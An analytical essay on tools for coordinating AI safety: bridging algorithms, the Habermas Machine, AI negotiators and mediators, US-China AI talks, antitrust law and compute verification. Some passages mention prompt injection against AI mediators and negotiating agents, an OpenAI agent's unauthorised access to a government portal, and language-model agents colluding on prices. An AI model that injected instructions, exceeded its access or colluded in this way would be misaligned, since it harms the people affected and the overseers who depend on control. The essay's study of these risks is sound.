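| Partisan note | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bridging note | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If nine in ten raters belong to the first camp, the partisan note averages 0.82 and the bridging note 0.80, but only the bridging note passes.

The number of ratings also matters. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on large values works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. Suppose a note's ratings are on average 0.5 higher than the other terms predict. With 20 ratings, its score is 0.5 × 20/(20 + 8.97), or 0.345, and it stays hidden. With 40 ratings and the same average, its score is 0.408, which is high enough for the note to be shown.

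Many good notes never get those extra ratings. Laprevotte looked at older notes that would have passed if similar ratings had kept coming, and 44% of them received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Meta publishes 6% of notes. X publishes about 9%, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. The studies Laprevotte cites found that displayed notes cut resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%, so the delay allows more resharing.

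Laprevotte proposes to publish a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published about 75% of the notes that X published, plus almost 36,000 that X did not. But for notes that both systems published, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours.

Bridging may also change how people rate. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after X changed the algorithm. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps after the change (a score for this fell from 0.74 to 0.65), but the share of hostile interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators scored a sample of 160 notes. Notes from after the change scored better on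 average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

People seem to have started disagreeing more as individuals and less as groups. The new algorithm may not be the cause, because the platform was changing in other ways at the same time. But the pattern also appeared among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers are less likely to be the cause.

### The Habermas Machine

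An AI mediator can write new statements, while Polis and Community Notes can only choose among those that people have already written. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It works in five steps.

1. Each member of the group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
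2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election and presents the best drafts. The members rank these themselves.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

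Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain across several experiments. One experiment compared it with human mediators, using 439 people in 75 groups. One member of each group, who received some training and was promised a bonus, wrote statements to compete with the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs who couldn't revise their statements after criticism, and it doesn't show that the AI would beat a professional mediator.

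The groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. However, an exploratory analysis found a similar shift when the human mediator's statement won. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having someone hear each person privately and then propose a text, rather than from using AI.

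Minorities made up 29% of the members on average. Their weight was also 29% in the first statements and rose to 36% in the revised ones, presumably because they had the most to criticise.

The 2024 system ran on Chinchilla, a model far weaker than today's. Newer models surely write better statements, but that may not make discussions better. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) put people in groups of three to divide money between charities, with or without an AI facilitator in the chat. Average satisfaction was 4.5 without a facilitator and with either of two styles of facilitation. Participants felt slightly more heard without the AI (4.5 against 4.4), but the difference was too small to matter. However, dividing a charity budget is a friendly task, and a mediator may help more when people start out hostile.

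Human attention is another limit. AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. Some people also don't want an AI mediator, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that willingness to accept one can be much lower in certain groups. If those groups don't take part, the system will find common ground only among everyone else.

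*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a group statement can set out a range of views and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. For AI policy, such a record might be more useful than a forced consensus, since negotiators need to know exactly where the parties differ.

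### Compared with a citizens' assembly

The human alternative is a citizens' assembly, a small group selected at random to resemble the population. Its members hear from experts and discuss the issue with help from trained facilitators. Austria's Klimarat, an assembly on climate policy, met over six weekends in 2022.

| | Time per participant | People reached | What participants do |
|---|---|---|---|
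| Citizens' assembly | Several weekends | A small representative group | Question experts and talk face to face |
| Polis | About 4 minutes in a typical first session | Median of 332, with 33,421 in the largest conversation | Vote on short statements and sometimes write one |
| Community Notes | As much as they like | Nearly a million contributors by the end of 2024 | Write and rate notes |
| Habermas Machine | About 15 minutes per question | Groups of about five, with 200 people in the largest trial assembly | Write opinions and criticisms |

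*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice using political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that it is hard to have mass participation, equal influence and careful thought all at once. Assemblies give up mass participation, while Polis loses most of the careful thought because fewer than one in ten participants return for a second session.

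The 2024 study included a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, representative of the British population, discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. It saved time partly by leaving out the fact-finding and expert testimony of a normal assembly. That may be acceptable for questions about prisons or the retirement age, which most people already know something about. But very few people would know much about whether a particular safeguard for frontier AI is adequate, so an assembly on that question should keep the expert testimony.

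Assemblies are expensive, but the savings from replacing one with software are hard to estimate. Polis is free to download, and the Habermas Machine writes statements in seconds, while human mediators took minutes. Organisers still need someone to moderate the statements, and they have to recruit a representative sample if they want a representative result.

The Klimarat combined the two methods. Its organisers ran five Polis conversations alongside the assembly, so the members could consider the views of more than 5,000 people. This seems the most sensible use of Polis on a difficult subject, because the assembly members can see which concerns are widespread and have time to work out what to do about them.

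### Manipulation

People already try to manipulate Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it about a day later, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign worked. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

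False consensus is a more serious problem for a tool meant to find real consensus. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality Community Notes on X over the threshold. They tested only the core algorithm, without X's other defences, and X has since deployed fixes. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X, and they could do the study because X publishes its code and ratings. Meta doesn't publish its version. According to Laprevotte, Meta has concluded that its system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

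Polis normally identifies participants by a browser cookie, so it can count one person as several. Organisers can require a login, though this is likely to put some people off.

The Habermas Machine counts rankings, so participants gain little by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But it doesn't check facts, and a group with false beliefs may get a well-written false statement. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* also identifies prompt injection as a risk, where someone hides instructions to the AI in their own contribution. Forethought thinks this is manageable if participants can inspect what others submitted.

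People would have more reason to manipulate a consultation on frontier AI than a note about Jacqueline Kennedy. A typical Polis conversation has only a few hundred participants, and the AI industry, which spent heavily on the midterms, could easily afford to send the same number of people. An organiser could prevent this by admitting only a randomly invited sample, but the consultation would then lose the openness that makes Polis cheap.

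### Agreement too vague to use

Vague statements win support from every camp most easily. For example, almost everybody would agree with Amodei that developers should take adequate time to make AI safe, and rivals can endorse that without changing anything they do.

Agreement is also common in these tools. In Gelauff's data, about 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. In the British virtual assembly, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. This could encourage a minister, but it doesn't show which prisoners participants would release or which sentences they would shorten. On Brexit, where the choice was concrete and familiar, opinions didn't move at all.

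This problem is partly under the organiser's control. A statement is useful for policy if it rules out something that a party might otherwise do. "No company should deploy a new frontier model until outside evaluators have tested it" would win less support than a call for adequate care, but a government would learn much more from 60% support for it in every opinion group. Organisers can write opening statements of this kind, and could instruct an AI mediator to reject drafts that forbid nothing. The 2024 Habermas Machine learned mainly from participants' approval, which does not reward specificity.

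Even a precise statement only describes what the public would accept. The companies and states that would have to sign an agreement also need to trade concessions in private, through human or AI negotiators.

### When the results reach someone with power

X decided in advance to let an algorithm choose which notes appear under posts, so no one in authority has to approve them. Governments don't delegate decisions to Polis in this way. They can ignore the result, so its influence depends heavily on what officials promise before the voting starts.

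The most famous example is from Taiwan. In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers run with government support, used Polis as one step in deciding how to regulate Uber. Officials had agreed to use the points of consensus as the agenda for talks with Uber and the taxi industry. In May 2016 the government pledged to adopt these points, which included letting taxis be colors other than yellow and requiring ride-hailing apps to show the driver's identity and an estimated fare.

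These demands were specific, they concerned a service the ministry already regulated, and the ministry took part in the discussion. Officials also needed a decision because Uber was operating and taxi drivers were angry. The case shows that Polis can contribute to a rule when a government wants help, but it is weaker evidence that Polis can influence a government that doesn't want help.

vTaiwan has since used the same method on AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation in which Polis found five opinion groups, and moderators then brought people from different groups together to discuss the most divisive statements. Five is the most that Polis can report, so there may have been more. The study measured whether participants' opinions moved closer together, which is a different question from whether the government changed a rule.

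More governments are trying Polis. Gelauff lists a 2025 project on Hawai'i's economic recovery, run for a state planning office, and a version for Britain's Department for Education. The data files that Polis produces contain the statements and votes but not what officials promised or did, so someone studying the Hawai'i files could not learn whether the state had promised an answer or given one. A government could easily fix this by publishing, before the vote, a date by which it will accept or reject each point of consensus and give reasons.

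Meta made a promise of this kind to its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews its content decisions. It asked the Board how to choose countries for an expansion of Community Notes and promised to respond publicly within 60 days. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) said that notes could help if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but could be dangerous in repressive states and during crises. The Board also asked Meta to report every six months on its criteria for choosing countries. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June, marks this recommendation as "implementing in part" and says the company will discuss the format of the reports with the Board. Meta's promise required it to respond publicly but let it decide how much of the advice to accept.

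AI companies have also consulted the public about their own models. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for people to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared several assumptions that the teams had hardly discussed. Moats and Ganguly would like more participation that starts outside the technology industry. Anthropic used Polis with about a thousand Americans to draft principles for a language model. Both companies chose to ask how a model should behave and did not ask whether to build a more powerful one.

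Nobody has shown that any of these tools changed a decision about frontier AI, such as delaying a model or accepting a limit on training. Forethought argues that tools like the Habermas Machine could help developers choose caution together. The AI systems it describes interview up to 300 people privately, map their disagreements and propose next steps. Such systems could plausibly help a group whose members already want an agreement but don't know how much they have in common. The leaders of the biggest American labs have publicly endorsed a slower pace, so they may not need a tool to discover that they agree. They still have to settle what a slower pace means, and each has to believe that the others will keep to it.

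## Bargaining between rivals with diplomats and with AI negotiators

Rivals often fail to make a deal that would leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would do each side damage worth 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory is better for both than a war.

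States may still fight because they have private information about their own strength and determination, and a reason to exaggerate both. A might demand 0.8 because it thinks B is bluffing. States may also fight when neither side is hiding anything, if one can't trust the other's promises. If B will be much stronger in five years, A may prefer to fight now, because B can't credibly promise not to demand more later. Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but he thought side payments could usually settle these disputes.

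AI developers have both problems. Each company knows more than its rivals about how close it is to its next model and how long it could wait. And a company that agrees to slow down may find a year later that a rival has used the time to overtake it.

### The limit on any mediator

Mediators can help with private information, but only up to a point. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever a buyer values an item more than the seller does. Their result applies when each side knows only what the item is worth to itself, either might value it more, both can walk away, and nobody else contributes money.

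In the standard example, the buyer's and the seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average combined gain would be 1/6. But buyers and sellers report their values honestly only if honesty is in their interest. For every worthwhile sale to happen, each side would have to expect a gain of 1/6, or 1/3 in total, which is twice what the sales create.

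The best possible procedure makes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. Since a difference of d has probability density 1 − d, the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64.

When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and those values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, trading whenever the buyer values the item more would produce an average gain of 1/6. Voluntary bargaining without an outside subsidy can achieve at most 9/64, or about 84% of that. A simple sealed-bid procedure can reach this limit. The buyer and the seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer who values the item at 0.6 offers about 0.48,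 and a seller who values it at 0.45 asks for 0.55, so they miss a sale worth 0.15 because each tried to get a better price.

This procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but they are the ones with the smallest gains. An AI mediator can't do better by inventing a cleverer procedure, because the theorem covers every possible procedure. To do better, it would have to check the private information. An outside subsidy could also make the missed sales happen, but in this example it would average 1/6, as much as the gains from all the worthwhile sales.

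AI might be able to do more of this checking than a human mediator could. A company might let an AI system read files it would never show a rival's lawyer, if the company were sure the system would reveal only its conclusion.

A negotiation over AI safety is much more complicated than a single sale, so the 84% is not a forecast. But the example suggests that bluffing mainly prevents deals with small gains. If mutual caution would prevent a catastrophe, the gain is large, and private information is probably a smaller obstacle than the fear that a rival will break the agreement.

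### How AI negotiators would work

Forethought has sketched a design for automated negotiation in which an AI delegate negotiates for each party. The delegate reads the background documents, asks the party it represents about important points that are unclear, and chooses a strategy.

The AI delegates communicate through a neutral mediator, another AI system run by a trusted third party. The mediator can receive confidential information from one side without passing it to the other. It looks for deals that all the parties would like and proposes them to the delegates, who take them back to their principals and explain the trade-offs.

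Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. It hopes to design systems in which lying rarely helps, or in which it is hard to tell when it would. It also says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's real interests. A chief executive who likes to hear that rivals are about to give in might get a delegate that keeps saying so. Forethought therefore suggests starting with small matters, such as office temperature.

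AI companies would also have difficulty finding a neutral mediator. They would probably want a very capable model for the job, but the companies that build such models are the ones negotiating. An open model, which anyone can download and run, would be easier for all of them to inspect. However, most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese companies promote open ones, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Even an open model could have a hidden bias.

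### A worked case

Suppose three AI companies consider a rule that nobody may deploy a new frontier model until outside evaluators have tested it for four weeks. The companies would have to provide the 100 units of computing time the evaluators need each month. Each company would accept the rule if the other two did, but none wants to say so first, because its rivals would learn how much it is willing to give up.

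Instead, each company's delegate tells the mediator its terms in confidence.

| | Most computing time it would give | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | The rule also covers models that companies use only internally |
| Company B | 45 | Minor updates are exempt |
| Company C | 30 | It gives less than either rival |

The conditions are compatible, and the limits add up to 125 units. The mediator proposes a rule that covers internal use and exempts minor updates, with each company giving 80% of its limit (40, 36 and 24 units). The executives see only this proposal, which takes effect if all three accept it. If the mediator had found no deal, it would have told them so and deleted the information it had received, so a failed negotiation would reveal much less than it does now.

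The proposal could still reveal the companies' secret limits. B knows it is giving 80% of its own limit. If it guesses the mediator used the same percentage for everyone, it can divide its rivals' shares by 0.8 and work out that their limits were 50 and 30. The mediator could prevent this by varying the percentages, but then some companies would have to give a higher percentage of their limits than others.

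Bluffing could also prevent the deal. If each company understates its limit by a quarter, hoping to contribute less, the total falls to about 94 units and the mediator finds no agreement. The mediator could check some claims, for example by examining C's computing records if C says it has only 30 units to spare. But A's limit may depend on how much its executives care about safety testing, and there is no record of that.

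Even if everyone is honest, a company that skips the four weeks of tests can release its product first. The agreement would still need someone to check that the tests took place, and a penalty for companies that skipped them.

### Experiments with AI negotiators

Researchers have mostly tested AI negotiators on everyday bargains. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes an international competition that MIT researchers organised. Entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in well over 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents, which were positive, expressed gratitude and asked questions, did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection against the other side's agent.

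The success of warm agents is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how companies train their models. An agent trained to be agreeable may respond well to friendliness, but one trained to bargain hard for a state might exploit it. The prompt injections are more worrying for negotiations between AI companies, which employ many of the people best at manipulating models.

In Project Deal (2026), Anthropic had Claude models buy and sell belongings with real money for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. The models made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. The stronger models got better terms, and the people with weaker models didn't seem to notice.

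AI delegates could be less attractive to a company that is behind, because the company with the best model would also have the best negotiator. The weaker company would have a good reason to insist on human negotiators or on a single mediator for everyone.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) found that, in four simulated settings with shared resources, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A race between AI developers has the same structure as the shared pasture in Hardin's tragedy of the commons, so giving every company its own loyal agent could reproduce the race inside the negotiation.

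But a single agent can serve everyone only if they all agree to use it, and the experiment assigned the agents instead of letting participants choose. The United States and China are unlikely to let the same AI system represent both of them. A mediator that only makes proposals is a compromise, since each government could still refuse its proposals.

These experiments show that AI agents can reach agreements on ordinary matters, but they provide little evidence about whether rival states would accept an AI's proposal. None of them involved a negotiator who could lose a war or a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

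### What the United States and China have agreed

Human diplomats have reached some agreements on AI, though none limits its development. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the two governments have held three summits in 2026, and they expect to hold a fourth in Miami in mid-December.

At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Berkowitz adds that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

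*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The State Council called it AI, as did *Urgent* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

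The missing details matter more than the different names, which probably make little difference. Berkowitz pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what the governments would tell each other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert.

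US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the governments to share practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

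Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying first that this applied to "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

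The table summarises the results, together with a British proposal.

| | Agreed or proposed | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Any limit on development |
| US-China incident channel | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, who staffs it and what follows an alert |
| US-China military pledge | Keep humans involved in major military action, by Bessent's account | What "major" and "involved" mean |
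| Manchester Compact | Britain will seek an agreement on human control in 2027 | The text and the countries that will join |

### What these talks can achieve

The incident channel could still be valuable. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If it had broken into a Chinese military network instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American attack. A quick call explaining that a company had lost control of an agent could prevent retaliation, if China believed it.

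A hotline between governments would depend on companies telling their own governments promptly, so it needs domestic rules that make them report serious incidents within hours or days. Australia's government didn't hear about the Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

In Fearon's terms, the channel and the dialogue help with the problem of private information. They could prevent a misunderstanding and show each government how seriously the other takes the danger. They would do nothing to stop either country from breaking a promise to slow down, though neither has made such a promise.

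Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain why the leaders could agree on it. Promising to keep a human involved in a major attack doesn't require either country to give up its position in the race, and both countries' generals probably want a human involved anyway. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two sides might build trust by starting with farm goods, which he considered much easier to discuss than AI or chips.

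Negotiations on the harder subjects are going badly. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. On the day of the meeting, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), whose headline describes how far apart the leaders were.

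Each side has also suspected that calls for caution are a trick to help the other. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and Chinese state media said Amodei's warnings were meant to give the United States an advantage. Amodei had made the Chinese interpretation easier to believe by asking for cooperation on pacing while wanting to keep the chip restrictions.

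A country that is behind would find that offer hard to accept, because it would have to slow down and stay behind. The United States could offer to relax the restrictions on chips in return for limits it could verify. But if the agreement later collapsed, China would be more capable than before, because the United States can't take back chips that China has already installed. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which better communication can't solve.

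Small agreements can still be useful. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit mattered because it created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating, even though it produced no major breakthrough. Before the summit, the China specialist Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible". Sacks thought the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI was a risk to both countries. They have now done that, which makes it easier for officials to discuss AI without looking weak at home.

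The November deadline is a modest test of whether the dialogue will do more. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's comments after Shenzhen covers the military pledge, chips and trade, but does not mention any exchange of testing practices. If the governments have compared their methods, publishing even a short list of the tests they discussed would show that the dialogue involves more than summit statements.

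### Unofficial talks and the Manchester Compact

Scientists and former officials can discuss possible terms without committing their governments. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a statement proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others covered power-seeking, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving the people responsible for the system.

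These terms are much more specific than anything in the governments' announcements, but the scientists could not make any laboratory follow them. Unofficial talks can save diplomats time by finding wording that experts on both sides accept, which former officials can then recommend to people in government. In September Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

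Britain will seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact through the G20, which includes both the United States and China, and hopes to involve more countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) describes the proposed compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

Independent checks make this proposal more ambitious than the US-China dialogue, at least on paper, but they could also be the hardest part to keep in the text. G20 agreements usually need every member's consent, and Trump has rejected global regulation of AI. Britain may have to make the compact vague or accept that at least one of the two superpowers will refuse it.

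A precise compact without the United States could still make companies disclose incidents in the countries that joined. A vague compact that included both superpowers might be a better start if it named specific tests or reports for officials to negotiate next. But it could also end up requiring nothing, since every government can say that it already keeps humans in control.

### Antitrust limits on company agreements

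Companies also have to worry about antitrust law, as the subscribers' lawsuit against the American labs shows. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of legal action may deter labs from cooperating on safety, even if their fears are unfounded.

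The legal risk depends on what AI companies agree to do. Felstead's examples include testing each other's models, sharing information about incidents, pooling computing time for safety work and pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with a voluntary arrangement for sharing information.

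Testing each other's models still leaves the companies free to compete. A joint pause is much riskier legally, because it could look like an output restriction, in which competitors agree to supply less. The companies would presumably reply that the pause made everyone safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had forbidden competitive bidding, arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

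The labs could try to distinguish their case by arguing that joint testing produces better models, a benefit courts can consider. But the claim that rivals should agree not to race because racing is dangerous is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument.

Having the government mediate the talks, as Amodei requested, might not solve this problem either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies would have had no immunity even if government employees had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. The safest solution would be a law from Congress. Felstead suggests modelling one on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, with additional guidance from regulators.

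The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. This could help labs that want to develop tests together. A promise to train fewer or smaller models isn't joint research, so Congress would have to write a separate exemption for it. Congress could restrict the exemption to limits that a public agency had approved, to keep companies from using safety as an excuse to raise prices.

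American companies are generally free to lobby together, however. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which comes from two Supreme Court cases in the 1960s, protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. The labs could therefore ask Congress to impose the same slowdown they might be sued for arranging privately. This gives companies that want to cooperate a strong practical reason to work through the government.

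Replacing meetings with an AI mediator wouldn't remove the legal risk. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The government objected to how the software combined the landlords' data, which it could do without the landlords ever meeting. A mediator that collects AI companies' secret plans and recommends how much each should train would work similarly.

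### Cartels and coup plots

Rivals may need confidential tools to agree on safety, but the same tools could help people make agreements that harm others. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses.

AI agents may be able to raise prices without anyone asking them to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let AI agents set prices in simulated markets. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A mediator that could see every company's costs and propose a price would make collusion easier still.

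Coup plotters face a problem much like that of the three companies in the worked case. An officer might be willing to join if enough others did, but asking them is dangerous because any of them could report the conversation. A confidential mediator could collect conditional offers and reveal them only once there were enough for the coup to succeed. Societies now get some protection from plotters' difficulty in trusting each other, and this tool would weaken that protection.

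Forethought takes these dangers seriously and argues for advancing only carefully chosen designs of coordination technology, though it isn't yet confident which ones are best. It still wants work to begin, because the benefits could be very large and it expects other people to build these tools anyway, perhaps with less care. It also thinks good tools could help the rest of society coordinate against cartels and plotters.

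The argument that others will build the tools anyway is reasonable for ordinary business negotiation, where companies can make money from them. It is less convincing for highly secure mediators, which Forethought itself says are technically difficult. Forethought also expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business. A charity or government that paid for such a mediator might make it available years earlier to both diplomats and plotters.

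Forethought thinks transparent facilitation, in which people can see what others have contributed, has little potential for misuse. But rival AI companies want confidentiality because they don't want to reveal their plans, so the designs that are safest for society may be the least useful in the most important negotiations.

A partial solution is to keep the parties' limits secret but make the negotiation public. An official mediation service could publish the participants, the topic and any agreement, and let an antitrust regulator observe. AI companies negotiating over safety tests could accept these conditions fairly easily, but a cartel or a group of plotting officers could not. Such a service couldn't stop people from building a secret mediator, so governments would also need to decide who may run the most secure systems and for which purposes.

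## Checking and enforcing an agreement

Once AI developers have agreed on terms, each can still gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a payoff of 3 if both sides are careful but 4 if it races while its rival is careful. Verification, or checking whether a party is keeping the agreement, removes this temptation only if a developer loses something when it is caught cheating.

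### Detection and penalties

Let d be the probability that monitors catch a cheat in time to respond, and L the loss the cheat then suffers. Cheating is worth 4 − dL on average, so keeping the deal pays if

3 ≥ 4 − dL, which means dL ≥ 1.

| | d | L | dL | Does keeping the deal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring, light penalty | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| Poor monitoring, heavy penalty | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | No |
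| Good monitoring, heavy penalty | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | Yes |

A very large penalty could in theory make up for a low detection rate, but only if monitors rarely accuse honest developers. With L = 30 and no false accusations, monitors would need to catch only one cheat in 30. If they wrongly accuse an honest developer with probability f, being careful is worth 3 − fL, and the condition becomes (d − f)L ≥ 1. With f = 0.1, an honest developer gets 2.7 when L = 3 but 0 when L = 30. It would get 1 from an open race, so it should refuse to sign an agreement with the larger penalty.

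Tools mostly raise the chance of detecting cheating (d), and institutions mostly supply the loss that follows (L). A sensor can reveal a secret training run, but a regulator or a rival government has to penalize the developer. Some measures don't fit this division. A law that protects whistleblowers raises d without any new device, and a chip that blocks unapproved work reduces the gain from cheating before anyone imposes a penalty.

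### A duty to declare large training runs

Many proposals for limiting AI start with compute, the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers can't do without it.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a deliberately demanding example. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation on certain chips, and let the other side monitor it. The agreement's purpose is to give both countries warning, and it would not limit what either builds.

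1. National laws require AI labs, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them.
2. A technical secretariat that both countries govern receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If a company owns 50,000 chips and its records account for only 40,000, the secretariat can ask what the rest are doing.
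3. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat requests managed access, which is an inspection with limits on what the inspectors may see.
4. The two countries decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows. The consequences get heavier by steps, for example from extra inspections to a suspension of access to each other's markets.

The checks have to take place while the model is still training. As Daley points out, discovering a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. A large run can last for months, so a challenge procedure that takes a few days would leave time to respond, but one that depends on arranging a summit probably would not.

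Weak enforcement might be enough for this agreement because it requires so little. A country that is allowed to train whatever it likes gains less from hiding a training run than it would from breaking a ban. If secrecy is worth only 0.2 to the country, dL needs to be only 0.2, and even the poor monitoring in the table would be sufficient.

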